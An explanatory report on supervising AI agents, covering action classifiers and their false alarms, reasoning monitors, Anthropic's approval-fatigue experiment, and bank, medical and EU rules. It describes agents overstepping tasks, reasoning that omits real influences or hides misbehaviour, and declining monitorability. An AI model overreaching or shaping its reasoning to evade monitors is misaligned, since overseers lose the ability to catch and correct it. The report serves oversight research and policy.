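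With 10 dangerous actions, about 2% of alarms would be real at any miss rate between 9% and 30%, so the uncertainty about that rate makes little difference. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, roughly one-fiftieth of the rate Anthropic measured. Using the fast check alone would catch about one more dangerous action but block about 8,500 harmless ones.

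The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to do the work, and the user may never notice. If the company instead sent all 408 alarms to an employee who spent five minutes on each, the review would take 34 hours and find eight dangerous actions. With about 50 false alarms for every real one, the employee might also stop expecting to find real ones.

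Even a rare error becomes likely over a long run. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless checked actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, chance of at least one false block. The errors probably aren't independent, since an agent that repeats a command the classifier wrongly flags may be blocked each time, while another agent finishes with no blocks. The average is 0.8 false blocks per run either way, but clustered errors would affect fewer runs and be more likely to trigger the limit of three refusals in a row.

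### What written reasoning adds

Actions often look the same whatever led to them. If the report agent opens the payroll table, it may have mistaken the table for sales data, or it may have decided that staff costs would improve the report. A sentence of reasoning such as "the manager didn't ask for payroll, but it would make the report more complete" would show that the agent was overreaching. A monitor could also read that sentence before the agent opens the table.

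*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning outperform those that see only its actions in practical settings, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that investigators found plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs after several serious incidents in 2026. Such evidence helps during an incident only if a monitor is reading it then. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

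A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached a decision. In a long calculation, the model may need the intermediate results it writes down. For a simple choice, such as which table to open, it can decide in its internal computation and still write a paragraph of reasons, which may leave out what determined the choice. A reader can't easily tell whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote.

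Researchers can test whether an agent's reasoning omits an influence by changing one thing in the agent's surroundings. For example, they could run the quarterly-report task with and without a note saying that the board hopes for growth above 5%. If the note raises the growth figure in the report but the reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out a real influence. This kind of test can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but not that it is complete.

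These omissions matter most when the actions look ordinary. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Training affects how informative a model's reasoning is to monitors. Researchers had reported that reasoning becomes more informative early in reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this effect depends strongly on the training data, including how varied it is. Developers can also reward good reasoning steps directly, a method called process supervision. But if a grader rewards reasoning for looking acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the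 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves open whether process supervision might improve safety enough to justify making reasoning less useful to monitors.

A company could use two monitors to combine Anthropic's approach of hiding the agent's text from its classifier with the evidence that reasoning helps monitors. One would be an action monitor like Anthropic's. The other would read the agent's reasoning and could raise an alarm but not overrule a block. Persuasive text from the agent could then weaken only the second monitor.

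Suppose the action monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and the reasoning monitor misses 30% (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, together they miss only about 5%. If the reasoning monitor also misses every dangerous action that the action monitor misses, together they still miss 17%. In either case, the company would have to handle false alarms from both monitors.

### Signs that monitoring is becoming harder

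In December 2026, AISI researchers reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning on hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that AISI measured this need with mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

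An agent that can solve a 40-minute problem without notes can also make more of its everyday decisions without them. But the test measures only an ability, so it doesn't show that agents conceal anything in ordinary work. AISI similarly found that recent models can better control what their reasoning shows when researchers tell them to, but gave no figures for how often this happens in real use. That control was still hard to sustain over very long reasoning. Earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning in this way.

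Better pretraining may be one cause of the trend. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions or work as an agent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing down their steps. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

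This link creates a difficult choice for developers, because better text prediction is also one of the main ways to make a model more useful. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has done. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to disclose and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

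The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. No monitor takes part in the scoring, so the model isn't trained to get a monitor's approval. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. The results don't show that such training could offset the effect of better pretraining in the largest models.

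### How far to rely on an imperfect monitor

Developers argue that a monitor can reduce harm without catching everything. Anthropic compares its classifier with turning off permission prompts altogether, as many users did before. In the base-rate example, those users would let all 10 dangerous actions through, whereas the classifier would stop about eight. Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of important systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accepts that reasoning monitors miss some misbehaviour and recommends using them alongside other safety methods.

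Imperfect monitors work best against behaviour that agents repeat. If a monitor catches only one instance in five, it still has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 instances (1 − 0.8²⁰), assuming its errors are independent. The developer can then investigate and correct the cause. The monitor has only one chance to catch an irreversible action, and the alarm has to lead to a quick response. In one incident at OpenAI that Rein cites, a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

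Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to argue that its own use of AI models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Risk Report first argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It then argues that safeguards, including monitoring, would probably prevent catastrophic harm if a model did misbehave. It calls prevention "likely" if the misalignment is known to Anthropic or appears only in certain contexts, but "somewhat likely" if it is undetected and present in all contexts.

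In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

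The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change during the company's review.

The developers' case and METR's doubts are compatible, because Anthropic's classifier can prevent many unwanted deletions even if the company's wider monitoring can't rule out a rare catastrophe. AISI interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, but the experts disagreed about whether watching and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm in future. METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low won't hold indefinitely, because developers are working to make their models more capable. As the models improve, Anthropic's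 argument will depend more on its monitoring, while the models' written reasoning may become less informative to those monitors.

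## People who approve and supervise agents

Companies usually rely on a person where rules and monitors fall short. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the company assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent requests permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it at any point. Whether a permission prompt gives someone control depends on what that person can find out before clicking.

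### What a reviewer needs to know

Suppose the quarterly-report agent asks the manager for permission to copy a file to a shared folder. The command is easy to read, but to judge it the manager needs to know whether the file contains the restricted customer's figures, who can open the folder, whether the report requires the copy, and whether anyone could undo it. The prompt may include none of this information, and some of it depends on what the agent did earlier, while the manager was in a meeting.

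According to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, follow a plan across many steps, and remember the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions. Scales of autonomy that give the user a role such as "approver" leave out this mental effort.

Agents also make frequent requests. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". That leaves enough time to read a command but not to open the file and check who has access to the folder. Among the 107 people who answered the survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. People may also overestimate how well they understand agents. In the full sample of 115, 73.0% believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour,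 but 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

### Anthropic's approval experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous request. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

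The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

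Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A person is a weaker backup for the classifier than the 13.6% figure suggests, because both tended to miss the same commands.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This decline is known as approval fatigue. But fatigue within a session can't fully explain why they missed so many, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

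Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of plans, which fits this picture but is harder to interpret. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user might approve 97% of them, and would be right to approve 99.9% if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The rejected plans do suggest that users read some of what an agent presents. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous step.

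### How much of the evidence survives

Anthropic had an interest in the result, as it made auto mode the default for several subscription plans a week after publishing the experiment. It also chose the dangerous commands, and commands that are clearly dangerous may be easier for its classifier to recognise than the mistakes agents make in ordinary work. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, whereas the version Anthropic described earlier in the year missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach.

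The testers were not working on their own projects, so deleting the wrong files would not have hurt them, and they didn't know the code well enough to recognise which files mattered. Both factors would make them worse reviewers than a project's owner. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Some of the decline over a session could also come from differences between testers. Someone who approves everything quickly will reach 50 prompts sooner than someone who investigates each one. The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. To compare people with the classifier fully, we would need to know how many harmless commands each blocked.

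Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

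Users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect the users or their tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions per 1,000 and 0.72 automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones the comparison can't show which mode prevents more harm.

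The experiment's main finding is more reliable. Allowing for chance, the testers' true rate is probably between about 12% and 16%, and more motivated reviewers would have to do several times better to reach 89%. It is reasonable to conclude that people who approve a stream of routine requests will miss most of the rare dangerous ones. The experiment doesn't show how well an expert would do with a few important decisions and time to examine them.

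### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some actions without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference small enough to be chance). Reading the finished code carefully won't reveal that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it, and only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

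Among people who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Developers of safety-critical systems approved more freely than others for six of the seven types. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts, but the link with awareness remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning staff about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough.

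These are self-reports, and some of the approvals may have been sensible, for example inside a sandbox. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two thirds of the 583 responses, mostly because people finished the survey too quickly, so the remaining sample may not be typical of developers.

### The irony of automation

Supervising a machine that usually works was hard long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. With less practice, operators lose both manual skill and knowledge of the process. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

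An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in without warning lacks this preparation, as does a manager who returns from a meeting to find an agent waiting for approval.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. A company can install an automatic alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to check them, so Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

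Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to agents and extend it, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work look for evidence and solve problems themselves less often. As their expertise fades, they rely more on superficial signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation. Agents trained on users' approvals may then learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make supervision harder as well as less effective.

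The evidence for these claims varies, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation:

| Claim | Evidence from people who use agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls with repetition | Anthropic's experiment; survey respondents who say they have become less careful | Studies of monitoring tasks and repeated security warnings |
| People accept plausible work unchecked | Interviews with developers who treated passing tests as proof of correct code | Studies of chatbots and automated advice |
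| Skills fade with disuse | Engineers' own worries | Bainbridge's plant operators; research on AI and critical thinking |
| Poor supervision trains agents to be harder to supervise | None yet; Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop | Chatbots that flatter users, and users who prefer them |

Some of the older findings don't transfer directly to agents. A plant operator had to notice a change on a silent display, whereas an agent stops and waits for a person to click. Its permission prompts are more like security warnings, which people learn to dismiss. The manual skill Bainbridge describes, such as bringing a process smoothly to a new level, also has little equivalent in code review. The argument that people forget knowledge they don't use carries over more easily. An analyst who hasn't calculated quarterly revenue for two years may well forget which contracts to exclude.

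The evidence that agents' supervisors lose skill is thin. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that many Anthropic engineers worried about losing the ability to write and critique code. Anthropic cautions that its engineers are in an unusual position, with early access to the newest tools. None of the studies described here tested the same supervisors over several months to see whether they got worse at catching errors.

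One objection is that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work proceeds. This difference makes supervising an agent harder than checking search results, but people can learn hard tasks, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. There is good evidence of approval fatigue among people who use agents. Lasting loss of skill is plausible but has not been measured.

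### Checking afterwards, watching live and steering beforehand

Approving single actions is only one way to supervise an agent. Passi and Singh distinguish three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering the agent before it starts. They studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks.

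Only an audit exposed the agent that had used one fly to represent a whole group. Audits like this take a lot of reading. In another example, five agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 29 minutes to read the log, and by then any harmful action would already have happened.

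Live monitoring leaves time to intervene, but the supervisor must know what to look for. One agent's task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs. These legs move in opposite directions when a fly walks, so if the lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and doesn't require reading the agent's log.

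It can also miss errors. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks right, but the labels no longer match the movements. The laboratory examined the results after its agents had run, so the example illustrates what a useful live display might contain but does not show that a supervisor would react in time.

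Steering can prevent errors, but it shifts work to the start of the task. The researchers debated whether to give the agent a short prompt, with only the goal, the data and the desired output, or a long one with intermediate steps and helper functions. The short prompt left the method to the agent. With the long prompt, the team's supervisor worried that they might "smuggle a solution" into the task and learn little about the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one used more tokens and therefore cost more. A company that only wants a correct report needn't worry about making the task too easy, but someone still has to work out the instructions and write them.

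The practices make up for one another's weaknesses. The manager of the quarterly report could specify that revenue means invoiced sales, compare the draft total with last quarter's while the agent is working, and afterwards trace a few figures back to the database. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers combine practices as they work, starting with configuration and planning. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how each practice can fail, but it was done in a laboratory that was testing agents and doesn't measure how often each one succeeds.

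### More output than people can read

All three practices become harder as people run more agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour an Anthropic employee worked. This figure excludes agents that run fully autonomously, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

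Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), reading a week of output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, more than the 168 hours in a week.

The study assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours of reading corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens a week. Much of that text is probably routine and not worth reading. But checking code usually takes longer than reading prose, and the estimate excludes the time needed to decide whether the work is right.

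*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. A company that measures output will see those waits as lost time, which puts pressure on people to answer quickly. The agents are also bad at indicating which requests are urgent. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who report an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger.

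Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents and sort their requests. The share of interactive sessions spent on this kind of "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Some of these tools are agents, so a person may be supervising the agent that decides which requests that person sees.

The study also found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, partly because agents can do much of the routine work that beginners used to do. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would not have. Hochstein likewise argues that companies that stop hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it develops the agents and encourages staff to use them for almost everything, but other companies could face the same problem as they adopt more agents.

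### Which remedies are likely to work

The most promising remedy is to ask people to make fewer but more meaningful decisions. The manager could approve the plan, the list of recipients and the finished report, while rules and a classifier handle the other requests. This would suit many users. In the survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

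Giving people fewer decisions to make does not necessarily improve those decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. This blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", which returned the decisions to them during the run, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

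Plan review has a different weakness, which is that an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The harness can enforce parts of a plan, for example by allowing email only to the approved recipients, but it can't check a line such as "analyse regional sales" in the same way.

Sampling helps find repeated problems. An engineer who reads for four hours a week covers about 1% of the 424 hours of output. If the engineer checks 1% of runs at random, a fault that affects 300 runs has about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), while a fault that occurs once has a 1% chance. The engineer must still recognise the fault. Sampling also doesn't prevent the first harmful action, so it can't replace approval for irreversible steps.

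Breaks and rotation address fatigue, but in Anthropic's experiment, testers would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands if they had all stayed as alert as they were early in the session. Rotation may do more for skill if people spend some of their time working without an agent. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A company could have an analyst prepare one quarterly report a year without the agent, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

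A company can test its supervision by planting harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to do well on the tests without supervising better. Bainbridge also warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Companies should probably tell staff that some requests are tests, and use the results to improve the approval prompts rather than to rate individuals.

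Better information may also help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. The diffs may not be the cause, since careful people may be more likely to inspect them, but showing the exact effect of an action takes little effort.

Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to stop the work and a reason to use it. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to run again. But a manager whose quarterly report is due at 5 pm has an incentive not to stop work on it at 4:50. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval and removing targets that reward volume. A separate reviewer will know less about the task, so the company has to provide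 the time and records to make up for it.

### Who is to blame when supervision is nominal

Suppose the manager has approved 50 requests this morning and approves the 51st, which sends the restricted customer's figures to the partner. The log records the approval, but not that the prompt showed only a file name, that the company had put one person in charge of six agents, or that somebody else had given the agent access to the restricted table.

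Passi and Singh describe people in this position as "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. They absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A company can therefore have a reason to keep an approval step even when it prevents little harm, because the step leaves a named person responsible.

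Not every approver should be excused, because people who face no consequences have less reason to look closely, and the manager did have the power to refuse. It is fairer to judge approvers by what they could realistically have noticed and done. A manager who had half an hour to read a one-page plan, understood it and could reject it bears much more responsibility than one who clicked through 50 file names between meetings.

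The rest of the responsibility lies with those who set the conditions for review. The agent's developer decides what an approval prompt displays and which records exist. The company that deploys the agent decides how many requests each person handles, how much time they have and whether they can stop the work without penalty. Passi and Singh recommend settling these matters before adoption, including what counts as an incident, who investigates it and which logs the supplier must provide. If a company's own tests show that reviewers miss most dangerous requests, it can no longer reasonably treat their approval as proof that an action was safe.

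## Laws and sector rules written for systems that stay the same

A company can decide for itself how to supervise an agent that prepares sales reports. In banking, medicine and some other fields, it must also follow laws and regulations. Most of these were designed for a finished system that someone can examine, approve and then monitor for changes.

### The usual sequence

The rules differ between industries, but they tend to follow the same five stages. A credit-scoring model, which estimates the chance that a borrower will default, fits them well. The quarterly-report agent does not:

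| Stage | Credit-scoring model | Quarterly-report agent |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Estimate the risk of default on personal loans | "Prepare the quarterly report", which leaves the agent to choose the records and methods |
| Validate | Compare the model's estimates with what happened to past loans | Run sample tasks, which cover only some of the possible paths |
| Approve | Approve one version for one kind of loan | Approve the model, tools and permissions, but not the steps |
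| Control changes | Validate again after retraining | Review changes people propose, but perhaps not the notes the agent saves |
| Monitor | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Check the finished report, and separately how the agent produced it |

The difference is clearest at the last stage. Suppose the scoring model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default. If defaults are independent and the prediction is right, the actual number will usually fall within about 28 of that. A bank that sees 260 defaults knows that something is wrong with the model or that the economy has changed. The agent produces four reports a year and makes no prediction that the bank can test this way. An analyst can check the agent's totals against the database, but has no similar benchmark for the steps it took.

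### US banks and the footnote on agents

US bank regulators revised their version of this sequence on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies and known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In its description of sound practice, a bank clearly states a model's purpose, usually validates the model before first using it, and then compares its outputs with real outcomes. The guidance also says that the people who challenge a model should have the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed.

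A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that uses agents is therefore still responsible for governing them, but has to work out the controls itself.

The exclusion has limited legal effect because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that uses an agent still has a general duty to operate safely, but banks and their examiners have no agreed description of good practice for agents to work from.

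The boundary is also hard to apply. Suppose a lending agent reads an applicant's documents, enters the income into a credit-scoring model and drafts a decision. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. Yet the Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model can be high-risk if misused, and the agent would be misusing the model if it entered pre-tax income where the model expects after-tax income. The bank therefore can't manage the scoring model's risk properly without examining the agent that supplies its inputs.

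Commentators disagree about what the footnote means. In American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that the exclusion doesn't remove the need for governance, while *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* emphasises how much bankers must now work out for themselves. More guidance may follow, as the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

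### What UK financial regulators expect

UK regulators published two relevant documents in November 2026. The first came on 19 November from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates how financial firms treat customers). It describes "effective practices" for AI-related cyber risks. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that these practices are non-binding and separate from the regulators' formal expectations.

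The practices are mostly about defending against attacks, but two are relevant to supervising agents. Firms should validate the output of advanced AI systems, because repeated assessments can give different results. Human oversight must also be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". That standard is hard for an approval step to meet, given how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved.

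The second document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November and deals with agents directly. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company supplies it. The firm must show that it understands how autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. The FCA links these expectations to the Consumer Duty, existing binding rules that require firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

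The FCA also recognises that a product may start outside financial regulation and later change into one that needs authorisation. For example, a budgeting agent might begin by summarising a customer's spending and save a note that the customer liked a suggestion about debt. Some weeks later, it might recommend particular loans and offer to apply for them. That may be credit broking, which can require authorisation, even though nobody decided to offer that service. A check at launch would have missed this. The FCA intends to assess agent services on an ongoing basis, including how they change.

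The Bank of England seems less certain that the current rules are enough. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, addressed to a parliamentary committee, the Bank expects risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. GRIP's *Bank of England calls for agentic AI regulation*, citing a speech by deputy governor Sarah Breeden, reports that the Bank has questioned whether its framework is adequate.

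### Medical devices with planned changes

Medical regulators have gone further than most in allowing approved software to change. A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise certain future changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

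A plan has three parts. Take software that marks possible fractures on X-rays:

1. The description of modifications lists the changes. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the software on images from two more makes of X-ray machine.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It might require the new version to find at least 92% of fractures in a set of images kept out of training.
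3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination.

The manufacturer can release the retrained version without another submission if it finds 94% of the fractures and passes the other tests, but the plan doesn't authorise its release if it finds 90%. The plan also doesn't cover using the software to look for tumours, because that is a different intended use.

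The guidance allows software to update itself automatically, but a learning agent is ruled out because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. For example, a hospital agent might gather a patient's records, suggest the next scan and save lessons from each case. It might save the lesson that patients from a certain clinic rarely have complications, which could lead it to suggest too few scans for them. The manufacturer couldn't have listed that lesson in advance or written a test for it.

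The plan could allow a narrower kind of learning. The agent might save only each radiologist's preferred layout, while ordinary software rejects any other note and a fixed set of tests runs after each update. But this works by removing most of the agent's freedom to learn. A manufacturer that builds on another company's language model has a further problem, because it can't describe changes that the model's developer hasn't yet decided to make.

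### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions or critical infrastructure. These obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three above. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, the obligations start on 2 August 2028.

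Article 14 will require providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unusual behaviour, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

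The quarterly-report agent is not high-risk as long as it reports on sales by region. Suppose the company bought it from a supplier and now asks it to rank individual salespeople for promotion. Annex III lists evaluating employees, so the agent would become high-risk. By changing the agent's purpose, the company would also take on the legal duties of a provider, including the duty to design for oversight.

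The company could easily meet some of Article 14 by adding a stop button and letting a manager discard a ranking before anyone acts on it. The rest is harder to meet because the agent keeps notes as it works. The manager may have learned the agent's limits from documents written when it was installed, but the agent now draws on several months of notes. To understand the current agent, the manager would need to know what those notes contain and which of them affected the ranking.

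### When a change is a substantial modification

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes into use. It needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

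Here is how the definition might apply to the agent once it has passed an assessment for ranking salespeople. These are interpretations, since the obligations haven't started and nobody has had to apply them to an agent's memory:

| Change | Would it be substantial? |
|---|---|
| The agent saves a note about the manager's preferred chart style | Almost certainly not, since it doesn't affect compliance |
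| The agent saves a note that staff in one region exaggerate their sales, and ranks them lower | Probably, if the provider didn't plan for such notes and the rankings become inaccurate or unfair |
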